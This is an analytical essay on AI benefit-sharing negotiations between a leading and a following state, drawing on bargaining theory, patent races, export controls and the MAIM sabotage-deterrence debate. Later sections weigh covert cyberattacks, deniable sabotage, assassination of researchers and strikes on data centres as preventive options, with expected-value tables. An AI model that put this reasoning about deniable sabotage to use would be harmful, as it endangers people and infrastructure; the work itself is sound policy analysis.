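Once the students had some practice, those with a higher chance of continuing rejected more offers. The evidence for this is weak across all second-round offers (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test) but much clearer among generous offers (p < 0.01). Generous offers give the better comparison because people in either group have a reason to reject an offer that is too low. Students with a 30% chance of continuing received an average offer of 0.63 in the second round, well below the predicted 0.73.

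The direction of the result supports Fearon's claim that caring about the future can make this problem worse, but the rejection rates do not match his model. Students rejected about half of the offers in the group where the model predicts no rejections, and accepted over a third in the group where it predicts no agreement. Tingley also varied only the chance of continuing and kept the shift in power constant, so the experiment did not test how large a shift has to be to cause the problem. The students also could not negotiate over the shift itself, as governments sometimes do.

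### When sharing chips or models strengthens the follower

So far the leader has grown stronger for reasons outside the agreement. But an AI agreement can also strengthen the follower, if the leader shares chips or models. The leader then has the same worry about the follower's promises. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns refused partly because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed, although both sides had wanted to avoid it.

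Fearon's (1996) *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* shows that in many cases a state should make concessions even though they strengthen a rival. In the model, two states bargain over territory, and the territory each holds determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. If the territory can be divided as finely as they like, and a small transfer changes the odds only slightly, they never fight. Instead, one side makes a series of small concessions, because the other can always ask for a slice too small to be worth a war.

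In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. The state making the demands can then take an extra c(1 − δ)² in each period, where c is the other side's cost of war and δ is the discount factor, which is higher for more patient states. If c is 1 and δ is 0.9, it can take 1% of the territory each period. If δ is 0.95, it can take only 0.25%, because a more patient state cares more about how each concession weakens it later.

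How far the concessions go depends on how strongly resources affect the odds. If a small advantage in territory greatly improves a state's chances, the initially weaker state eventually loses everything or nearly everything. If the effect is weaker, the concessions stop at a roughly equal division. A leader that is considering chip sales should therefore ask whether each additional batch will add more or less to the follower's bargaining power than the last one did.

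War becomes possible in this model when even the smallest transfer is too large, or when crossing some line suddenly changes the odds of winning, as taking control of a mountain pass might. One side must also be dissatisfied enough to prefer war to the status quo. The other may then refuse any concession, because the state that receives it can't promise not to exploit its new advantage. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size in the odds can cause war if the parties are patient enough. Powell reworked the model so that fighting destroys a fixed share d of the benefits, and found that war is certain only if the jump is at least d/(1 − d), the same threshold as in the earlier table. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the transfer would have to raise the recipient's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points.

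Chips mostly fit the case of gradual concessions, because a leader can sell them in batches, watch what the follower does and stop. The exception would be a batch that gives the follower just enough computing power to train a frontier model it could not train before. Model weights are more likely to produce a jump, because the follower receives the whole capability at once. Hosted access is easier to divide, since the leader can raise or lower the amount each month. So a leader may reasonably refuse to hand over the weights of its best model and still sell access to that model, or sell chips.

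The comparison is loose because Fearon's states give up territory under threat of war and receive nothing else in return. An AI leader might receive money or a commitment to safety rules, which would make the same loss of bargaining power easier to accept. A leader that shares the source of its growing strength can also reassure the follower, because sharing reduces the shift in power that made the leader's promises hard to believe.

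### Why a leader might limit its own growth

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) responds to the commitment problem by arguing that if a rapid shift in power would lead to a war neither side wants, the rising state can offer to gain less power. He starts with a two-period model in which the states bargain only over territory, and a large enough shift causes war. He then lets them bargain over military resources too, so that each offer sets both the division of territory and each side's future strength. War never occurs in this version, however large or fast the original shift would have been, because the rising state gives up the means to exploit its position and so doesn't have to promise restraint.

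States have sometimes accepted limits on their own military power. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. After the First World War, the United States began building a fleet that would have overtaken the Royal Navy. It then called a conference that led to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the powers limited their fleets and scrapped ships, including some still under construction. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by a treaty of 1951, placed two industries essential for war under a shared authority. Chadefaux points out that this let Germany's economy grow while making it harder to turn that growth into a sudden military advantage.

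A similar AI agreement might limit how much computing power the leader uses for training, or allow the follower enough chips to keep the gap from widening. Such terms would make a promise to share later easier to believe because the leader would gain less by breaking it. They would also give the leader less reason to stall.

But Chadefaux's result holds only if the leader can give up power without losing too much of what it values. A country can shrink its navy without becoming much poorer, but in AI the systems that bring in income are often the same ones that bring influence, so limiting the leader's power may also limit its profits. Chadefaux considers this case and finds that war can return if the two sides value the future differently. The danger is greatest when a patient state is declining and an impatient one is rising, because the impatient state won't make large concessions now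 to secure peace later. An AI leader that needs quick returns for its investors might behave the same way.

A state that limits itself to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against its other rivals. Similarly, an American AI company that slowed down to reassure China could lose customers to an American competitor that had promised nothing. Domestic politics can interfere too. Someone tried to assassinate Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi in 1930 after he signed a naval agreement that many in the army and on the right regarded as treason. Even if a government gets such an agreement approved, its successor may abandon it.

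Some capabilities also cannot be given up. A leader can switch off its chips, but its engineers will still know how to train a model. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it appears because skill and knowledge usually need material resources to have much effect. This argument is fairly persuasive for AI as long as frontier training needs large numbers of chips, but it would be weaker if the leader's advantage came from methods that worked with a modest number.

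### Growth that the follower can see

The AI leader's growth is partly a choice, because the leader decides how many chips to buy and which models to train. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that this changes the prediction. They write that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments rather than from economic growth that would have happened anyway. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because a state considering the investment knows that its rival would attack before it took effect, and so does not invest.

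Uncertainty removes this protection, because a state that can invest in secret may hope to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro therefore expect wars over deliberate shifts in power only when one side is unsure what the other is doing.

Training an AI model is easier to hide than building a battleship, so their result is less reassuring here than for a naval race. The result also depends on the follower's threat, because letting the follower watch will not deter the leader if the follower cannot effectively stop a training run. If the threat does work, the leader keeps the peace by giving up the growth it was waiting for, which may be worth more to it than the agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems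 and private information together create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

A leader that stalls may therefore find it hard to decide how much to reveal. To get a stepped split, it has to convince the follower that the leader's fallback will rise, but the same evidence may convince the follower that the follower will soon be too weak to enforce any promise. If the expected rise is small compared with the surplus, the leader can safely show its evidence and ask for better terms. If the expected rise is larger than the surplus, showing the evidence gives the follower a reason to act before the leader grows, unless the leader also offers to limit that growth.

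## Estimating how far the follower will race

A follower that expects to be weaker next year can use the delay to race, by spending money or effort to narrow the capability lead. When the follower expects a late deal, racing improves the terms it will get, because the two sides will base them on the gap on the day they sign.

### What narrowing the gap is worth

In the two-year example, if the leader stalls, the follower's share in year 2 is

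50 + (follower's fallback − leader's fallback) / 2.

With fallbacks of 20 for the follower and 66 for the leader, the follower's share is 27, and each point by which it narrows the gap adds half a point to that share. If the follower could raise its own fallback 10 points by training better models, and lower the leader's 10 points by giving away models that compete with the leader's products, its share would rise from 27 to 37. It would therefore give up as much as 10 points to do both. If the two sides had signed a binding split in year 1, the same effort would not have changed the follower's share.

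The leader can respond in kind. Suppose an effort of this size costs either side 6 and shifts the gap by 20 points in its favour. Their year-2 shares, after paying for any effort, are:

| | Leader makes no effort | Leader makes the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Follower doesn't race | Follower 27, leader 73 | Follower 17, leader 77 |
| Follower races | Follower 31, leader 63 | Follower 21, leader 67 |

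The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 4 by making the effort, whatever the other does, but if both make it, they split the 100 as they would have anyway and together spend 12, most of the year-2 surplus of 14.

The race can also make stalling a mistake. Without a race, the leader gained only 3 by stalling, ending with 113 instead of the 110 it would get from signing the fixed split. If it has to spend 6 to keep its lead, its total falls to 107, and if it lets the follower catch up, it gets 40 + 63 = 103. Both are below 110, so a leader that foresees the race should sign. Stalling is less likely to be a mistake before a permanent deal, when both sides have more at stake. With a δ of 0.94, an extra 10 a year from year 2 onwards is worth about 157 to the follower today, so it would race much harder. But the leader has 267 to gain by stalling, which is enough to cover the spending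 needed to keep up.

### What countries do while they wait for a climate agreement

The closest worked-out parallel comes from climate policy. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) studies how countries behave when they expect to negotiate later. Beccherle and Tirole wrote it after the 2009 Copenhagen conference put off binding limits on emissions.

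In their model, two regions each choose a policy in period 1, such as how strictly to regulate pollution or how much to invest in clean equipment. Lax policies make it more expensive to cut emissions in period 2. The regions then negotiate over emissions and a payment from one to the other. Each gets what it would have had without a deal, plus a share α of the surplus. When a region decides how lax to be, the prospect of late talks gives it an additional incentive equal to

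(1 − α) × (how much more laxity is worth to it without a deal than with one) + α × c × (how much laxity raises its no-deal emissions),

where c is the harm that a unit of emissions does to the other region.

The part weighted by 1 − α is an effort-substitution effect. The region prepares partly for a world in which talks fail and it pollutes more, so clean equipment looks less worthwhile. The part weighted by α is brinkmanship. A region that would pollute heavily if talks failed makes failure worse for the other side, so it can demand more. If the harm from pollution grows faster than pollution itself, being lax also helps the region by pushing the other region to cut its own emissions.

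The same weights apply to AI. If the follower takes a share α of the surplus, its total is

(1 − α) × its own fallback + α × (100 − the leader's fallback).

A follower that expects only a fifth of the surplus from a deal gains 0.8 points for each point it adds to its own fallback and 0.2 points for each point it removes from the leader's. It should therefore focus on its own chips and models, including chip factories it might not need if a deal gave it access to foreign chips. A follower that expects four-fifths of the surplus gains more by lowering the leader's fallback.

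Beccherle and Tirole find that delay always leads to more pollution after the agreement than an immediate agreement would have, and can lead to more than if the regions had never negotiated. In one case, governments can sell permits in advance that allow firms to pollute in period 2. They sell these permits if they expect to negotiate late, but would sell none if they negotiated immediately or not at all.

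A numerical version of this case shows how advance sales can cancel out the emissions cuts from an agreement. Suppose each region would emit 9 units under an immediate deal and 12 if there were never any talks. Before delayed talks, each sells 12 permits in advance, which would raise its emissions to 15 if the talks failed. The agreement then cuts emissions by 3, but this only brings them back to the 12 units each region would have emitted without any talks.

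The comparison with pollution permits exaggerates the waste in an AI race. Extra permits do nothing for the world as a whole, whereas people use the models a follower builds, and it would have built many of them anyway. The only waste is the follower's extra spending to improve its position in the talks. But if faster development also makes an accident more likely, other countries bear part of the harm, as they do with pollution.

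### When a follower gives up

In these examples, the follower benefits from narrowing the gap however far behind it is. But the economics of patent races suggests that a follower sometimes does better to quit. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms competing for a patent worth V. A firm pays c per unit of time for research, and its chance of making the discovery in that time, μ, rises with its experience. Its expected profit per unit of time is μV − c, which is negative at first and positive later. A firm can make money if it does the research alone, but if both firms stay until the discovery, both lose money.

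Under these conditions, even a tiny head start is enough to make the follower drop out. The leader will be the first to gain enough experience to profit from staying in the race even if the follower does too. The follower would then have to quit, so a follower that foresees this quits at once, even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's.

The follower keeps competing only if it has some chance of becoming the favourite. In one version of the model, the firms need a preliminary discovery before they can work on the patent, and a follower that makes this discovery first jumps ahead. In another, each firm sees the other's effort only after a delay, so the follower can overtake before the leader reacts. As this delay shrinks to nothing, the follower again quits at once. Both versions resemble AI, where a new training method could put a follower ahead and companies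 keep much of their work secret.

Harris and Vickers (1987) reached a less extreme result in *Racing with Uncertainty*. In their main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows.

The evidence that falling behind discourages followers is mixed. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's theory in a laboratory and found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and that the race did not become one-sided as the gap widened. In a later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tied players made the most effort, followed by leaders and then followers. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* finds that among disk drive manufacturers, those behind the leader innovated more. A leader would be unwise to assume that a follower will give up.

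The prospect of a deal can also keep a follower in a race it has no hope of winning. A patent goes to whoever finishes first, but in the two-year example each point the follower gains is worth half a point even if it never overtakes. The patent models fit better if the leader is close to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could impose its will on everyone else and keep doing so, because there would then be little left to bargain over.

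Copying also makes it easier to stay in the race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an AI follower that starts six months behind and advances through its own research and diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge. It distinguishes calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from catch-up time (how many months the leader could stop and still be ahead). A follower that can copy may need only a few months to make progress that took the leader a year. Catch-up time is therefore the more useful measure for an adviser who wants to know whether the follower will quit.

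### When both sides could lose control of the technology

Patent racers risk losing money, but states racing to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) might also lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this risk makes racing irrational under the assumptions its supporters use to justify it.

One version of the argument for racing requires two assumptions. Superintelligence must give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states must understand this and put their own survival first. But a rival that understood this would have good reason to interfere before the leader finished. A system that could defeat any army would also be disastrous for its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their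 country.

Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of this race. They propose a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. Their illustrative payoffs for one state are:

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50%.

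Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would race despite the danger. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds one. It would hold back if it could reduce its estimate of China's chance to below 10%, perhaps through inspections.

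In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leader and a follower with different chances of winning. Each state either races or pauses to maximise safety. A state that races has a better chance of winning, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measure the cost of catastrophe (C) against it. The other variables are the capability gap, the winner's advantage (W) and the uncertainty about the technology (σ).

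The follower pauses in response to a pause by the leader if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1,

where s is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when a racing state wins (0.85 here) and P is the leader's chance of winning when both do the same thing. The condition for the leader is the same, except that it uses the follower's chance of winning. Similar formulas show what each state does if the other races. When the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), they give these results:

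| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | never | C above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | never | C above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

When either outcome is possible, the states are in a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's. When the leader is far ahead, it may pause while the follower races. In the last row, racing against a leader that has paused raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader still has a 62% chance of winning, and it pauses to avoid adding to the danger.

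In this model, unlike the patent models, a follower is more tempted to race the further behind it is, because racing has no direct cost. The follower pauses only if C is at least 1.6 when the two are level and at least 3.6 when the leader has an 88% chance of winning. Frontier AI is very expensive in practice, so the patent models may better describe a follower with little money. A rich follower that regards second place as intolerable is closer to the one in Roussel and colleagues' model.

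The winner's advantage is the variable that benefit sharing could change. If the losing state kept 30% of the value of a safe win (W = 0.7), a follower with a 12% chance would pause when C was above 2.2 instead of 3.6. A sharing agreement would therefore give the follower less reason to race if the follower believed it, and the leader forgoes that effect while it delays the agreement.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their game has only two states, that each chooses just once whether to race or pause, and that both agree on the cost of catastrophe. They cite expert statements, polls and new safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly see this cost as high. Public concern is indirect evidence of what a government would do if its rival were about to win, and Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates.

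Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also predict that the follower will keep racing, using a model in which two companies can change speed at any time. Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable system gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a constant rate. If the risk is low, both companies race in equilibrium. If it is high enough, the leader may pause when it is too far ahead of safety research, but the follower always races until it catches up. The follower can do this without adding danger because only the leader's system creates it.

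A leader that slows down for safety can't count on the follower to do the same, and the lead it hoped to bargain with will shrink. Fudenberg and Koh find that the leader and follower are both less likely to slow down if they can hide new capabilities for a time, because either can then build a larger lead before the other responds. But greater openness does not always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a decision to stop is permanent, faster detection can tempt each company to wait until it sees its rival stop.

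### What China has done since the export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China's response shows that a large follower can promote domestic alternatives. Before the controls, the American chip company Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story. The controls stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, and by the time President Trump agreed to let the company sell it, the Chinese government had begun encouraging companies to use domestic chips instead.

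Huawei leads the domestic suppliers. The Straits Times reports in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) that the company plans to sell its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, from 2027 and is looking for customers in Malaysia and Egypt. Huawei's chips are still behind Nvidia's best, and it partly makes up for this by linking many together. Cao (2026) reports in *US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip industry* that other Chinese companies are turning to chips designed for particular tasks.

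Chinese companies now also train large models on domestic chips. Jeong (2026), in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*, a report for the South Korean news site iNews24, cites examples from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Huawei chips, and the delivery company Meituan trained another on 50,000 domestic chips. Chinese researchers have written software that runs on 35 kinds of chip from 21 manufacturers, so that developers depend less on Nvidia's software. But Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax, said a shortage of computing power was the biggest constraint on its M4 model, which he rated 50 out of 100.

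China is also giving models away. The Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports that a Chinese official promised to provide powerful open-source models to the world. Free models can lower the leader's bargaining fallback, because some customers will stop paying for American ones. They also improve the fallback of every country that can run them.

A follower might also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied that their R1 model had learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models. If a follower does catch up this way, the leader helps the follower whenever it releases a better model, and can slow the follower down only by restricting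 access.

Both Cao and the Associated Press present the growth of China's chip industry as a result of the controls. This is plausible, since Chinese companies that could not buy enough Nvidia chips had to find other suppliers. But the Chinese government kept promoting domestic chips after the United States agreed to sell the H200, so it evidently wanted independence as well as chips. It may also have expected the controls to return. Jeong reports that in November 2026 the United States extended them to Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. Huang's company lost sales because of the controls, which may have biased his account. Nobody can observe how fast China's industry would have grown without the controls, and the shortage Yan described suggests that they also slow China down.

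The controls therefore seem to have weakened China's current fallback by limiting what it can build, while giving it more reason to invest in what it can build later. They may also have weakened the leader's fallback, since Nvidia lost most of a large market. This case does not directly test the racing calculation, because the United States had not offered a benefit-sharing agreement that China was waiting for. It does show that a large follower can respond to pressure by investing heavily.

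### Countries that can change supplier

A country that can't afford to race can improve its position by finding another supplier. In the two-year example, a second supplier that kept the follower's year-2 fallback at 30 instead of 20 would raise the follower's share from 27 to 32, without any spending on frontier AI. If the country has to choose between suppliers, the second supplier is an outside option and helps only if its offer is worth more than the leader's deal.

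China has set up an institution that could play this role. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil and Serbia (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*), and most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Vietnam and Iran were among those that signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026).

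When China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation, he warned that a few countries and companies could gain a monopoly on AI. The proposal offered members training, joint research and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. A Chinese commentary summarised in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts this with an American approach based on export controls. The organisation is clearly meant to appeal to countries that fear being left out.

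How much WAICO improves its members' fallbacks depends on what it delivers. SESEC notes that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership or governance. Members may also have joined for diplomatic reasons, or because joining required little of them. If they can still buy American systems, membership gives them a better fallback without committing them to China. An American negotiator should therefore ask what a member can obtain through WAICO, such as computing power or engineers trained to run Chinese models. Open models alone would change little, since countries outside the organisation can download them too.

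## Estimating the risk of preventive pressure

A follower can also narrow the gap by slowing the leader down. Preventive pressure is action to stop or slow a rival before it grows stronger, ranging from trade restrictions and sabotage to war. Delaying an agreement encourages such pressure because it gives the follower a reason to act before the leader grows stronger, and time to do so.

### What a follower can do and what it risks

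The mildest form of preventive pressure is to withhold something the leader needs, such as a critical material. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney ranks the harsher measures China might take against an American superintelligence project. The first is cyberattacks on training runs and data centres. The second is sabotage that is hard to trace, such as paying American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. The third is assassinating leading AI researchers, and the fourth is missile strikes on data centres and power grids. The last two are nuclear: strikes on AI facilities, and a high-altitude explosion that would destroy electronics across much of the United States. Delaney expects the likelihood to fall greatly from the first of these measures to the last.

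A follower gains from such a measure if

chance it works × gain if it works > cost of carrying it out + chance of being identified × harm from retaliation.

In the two-year example, the follower gets 27 in year 2 if the leader stalls. If sabotage kept the leader's fallback at 40 instead of letting it rise to 66, the follower would get 40, a gain of 13. The other numbers in this table are invented to show how the calculation works:

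| Measure | Chance it works | Cost | Chance of being identified | Harm from retaliation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding materials | 50% | 3 | 100% | 3 | +0.5 |
| Covert cyberattack | 30% | 1 | 20% | 10 | +0.9 |
| Missile strike | 80% | 5 | 100% | 60 | −54.6 |

The missile strike is the most likely to work but is by far the worst choice for the follower. The cyberattack benefits the follower only because it probably won't be identified as the attacker. If the leader could raise the chance of identifying the attacker from 20% to 30%, the cyberattack would bring the follower a net loss of 0.1.

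The ranking also depends on what the follower thinks is at stake. If it expected to lose 100 points unless it stopped the leader, all three measures would be worth taking. Withholding materials (+44) and the cyberattack (+27) would still be better than the missile strike (+15), so a frightened follower would probably start with them, but it might go on to the strike if they failed.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, discusses deniability and what an attacker stands to lose in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even strong defences do little to discourage an attacker that loses almost nothing by trying, however small its chance of success. An attacker that expects to stay hidden is also hard to deter by threatening retaliation. But attacks small enough to hide may not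 achieve much, so a follower often has to choose between deniability and effect.

Mueller also doubts that a threat to retaliate in kind would be enough. A state that is losing the race might accept damage to its own data centres in return for damaging the leader's more valuable ones. The leader would have to threaten something the follower values more, and the follower might not believe such a threat.

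The leader can use the same numbers to decide whether stalling is worth the risk. Stalling before a two-year deal would gain it only 3, while successful sabotage would reduce its year-2 share from 73 to 60, a loss of 13. If it thinks stalling creates more than a 23% chance of successful sabotage, it should sign the fixed split, after which sabotage would no longer improve the follower's terms. Before a permanent deal, the leader has 267 to gain by stalling, so it could respond to a year's setback by waiting another year and lose only about 31.

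### China's rare-earth controls

China has shown how a follower can withhold materials. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets, electronics and some chipmaking equipment. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China's Ministry of Commerce began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them.

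The ministry announced much broader controls on 9 October, ten days after the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The new rules added five metals and covered some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value.

The October rules mention AI. In Announcement No. 61, the ministry said it would review case by case any exports for developing AI with potential military uses or for making advanced chips, which it defined as logic chips of 14 nanometres or below and memory chips with at least 256 layers. The April announcement had no such provision.

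The timing suggests that China was mainly retaliating for tariffs and export restrictions. Nothing in the announcements shows that it was trying to prevent an American lead in AI, and the rules would have affected carmakers as well as chipmakers. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April licensing system, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year.

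The episode matters for a benefit-sharing negotiation because China won a concession within weeks, openly and without violence. Withholding materials is also easy to reverse, which makes it useful in bargaining. Its main drawback is that customers start looking for other suppliers, so each use weakens the threat. A follower that expects to lose this leverage has another reason to use it early.

### The argument that sabotage will prevent a bid for dominance

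In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage can keep any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

A state that builds superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or keep control and may then be able to impose its will on its rivals. The rivals therefore have reason to stop the project without knowing which outcome is more likely, even if they believe the state means well.

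Rivals also have the means to disrupt a large AI project, which is much easier than protecting one. Data centres above ground cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the project during construction. It also would not stop hackers or disloyal employees. Covert sabotage is hard to recognise because training runs often go wrong in unpredictable ways. The developer may blame a bug when a rival has corrupted its data or made its chips fail more often.

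A state that understands all this should expect rivals to disable its project before it is finished, and so should not attempt it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists and does not depend on a treaty. States would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and only then to physical attacks or threats against other targets. The strongest form of the argument does not rely on missile strikes, which they think are probably unnecessary. They recommend that governments make these steps clear in advance, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar limit in 1972 by restricting defences against nuclear missiles.

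If this argument is right, a leader gains little by stalling, because it will never get the large lead it is waiting for. In the two-year example, a leader whose fallback stayed at 40 would get 100 by stalling, compared with 110 from the fixed split. The follower could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections or a share of the benefits.

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives a personal estimate for each. The first is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, Delaney puts the chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months at 60%. If it takes such action, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold. Small changes in the estimates make a large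 difference to this result, which would be 39% if each estimate were ten points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower. Delaney acknowledges that the claims also affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

### Objections about credibility, intelligence and thresholds

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates those objections and adds new ones.

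Critics doubt that the threat is credible because, they argue, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This objection is strong against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry with missiles, but weaker against an attempt to delay one project, which might depend on a few very large data centres. Delaney notes that computing power is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to sabotage, although a developer could spread its training across many sites. The objection also has little bearing on cyberattacks. It is uncertain how much cyberattacks could achieve against a well-defended developer, and the case for MAIM depends on them achieving a lot.

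The second objection is that a government would rarely know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. Delaney expects China to be able to spy on American projects fairly well, but points out that seeing what a system can do today is easier than predicting what it will lead to. Influential people in China have also been more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they stay sceptical, China could have good information and still not act on it.

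Even with good information, a government would have to decide when to attack. AI improves through many small steps, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single event that everyone can recognise. A leader could keep adding chips and lengthening its training runs without ever giving the follower an obvious reason to act. Delaney replies that an unclear limit can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. The follower could also reveal its limits through small acts of sabotage before trying anything worse.

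Unclear limits may make leaders more cautious, but they also make mistakes more likely. Rehman and colleagues expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoia, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that thought it could finish its new system before its rival attacked would have a reason to hurry, since the system might then prevent the attack. Mazarr adds that the comparison with the Cold War is misleading. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after being attacked, so neither had to strike first, whereas MAIM depends on striking first.

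This last objection seems to me the most damaging to the claim that the standoff would be stable, though it does not show that followers will refrain from sabotage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to develop gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country gains complete dominance. If so, a follower has less reason to act in any particular year. But he accepts that governments could still attack if they came to believe otherwise.

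Mazarr's alternative relies mainly on resilience, together with mutual promises of restraint. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI industry harder to disrupt. In the calculation above, resilience lowers the chance that an attack will work. But it may also give the leader less reason to keep a promise to share later, because a follower that cannot damage the leader's data centres has one less way to punish a broken promise. Mueller recognises that a state cannot protect itself as fully as possible and also reassure its rival by remaining vulnerable.

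### Four variables that affect the chance of attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lead to war. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Clark (2025) summarises their framework's four variables in *Import AI 430*.

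The first is the expected shift in the balance of power, including its size, speed and permanence. Followers would have time to catch up if AGI spread slowly through the economy and armed forces, but not if it improved itself and quickly changed the military balance. A short lead that followers could close by copying the technology is therefore less alarming than one the leader could make permanent.

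The second is how effective preventive action would be. An attack has to delay the rival long enough to matter. If AGI requires enormous data centres, a few may be obvious targets, so Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing and hardening data centres and building spares. If the important advance is a new training method, destroying a building may achieve much less.

The third variable is what a state stands to lose by attacking. This includes losses from the attack itself and from retaliation, as well as the risk of a wider war. A state that would never choose a general war might still attack if it thought it could avoid one.

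The fourth is whether the follower's leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They may expect a war, or expect the rival to make intolerable demands once it is stronger. Fearon's 1995 model describes the fear of later demands. Stalling can make that fear worse, since it shows the follower how the leading state behaves when delay benefits it.

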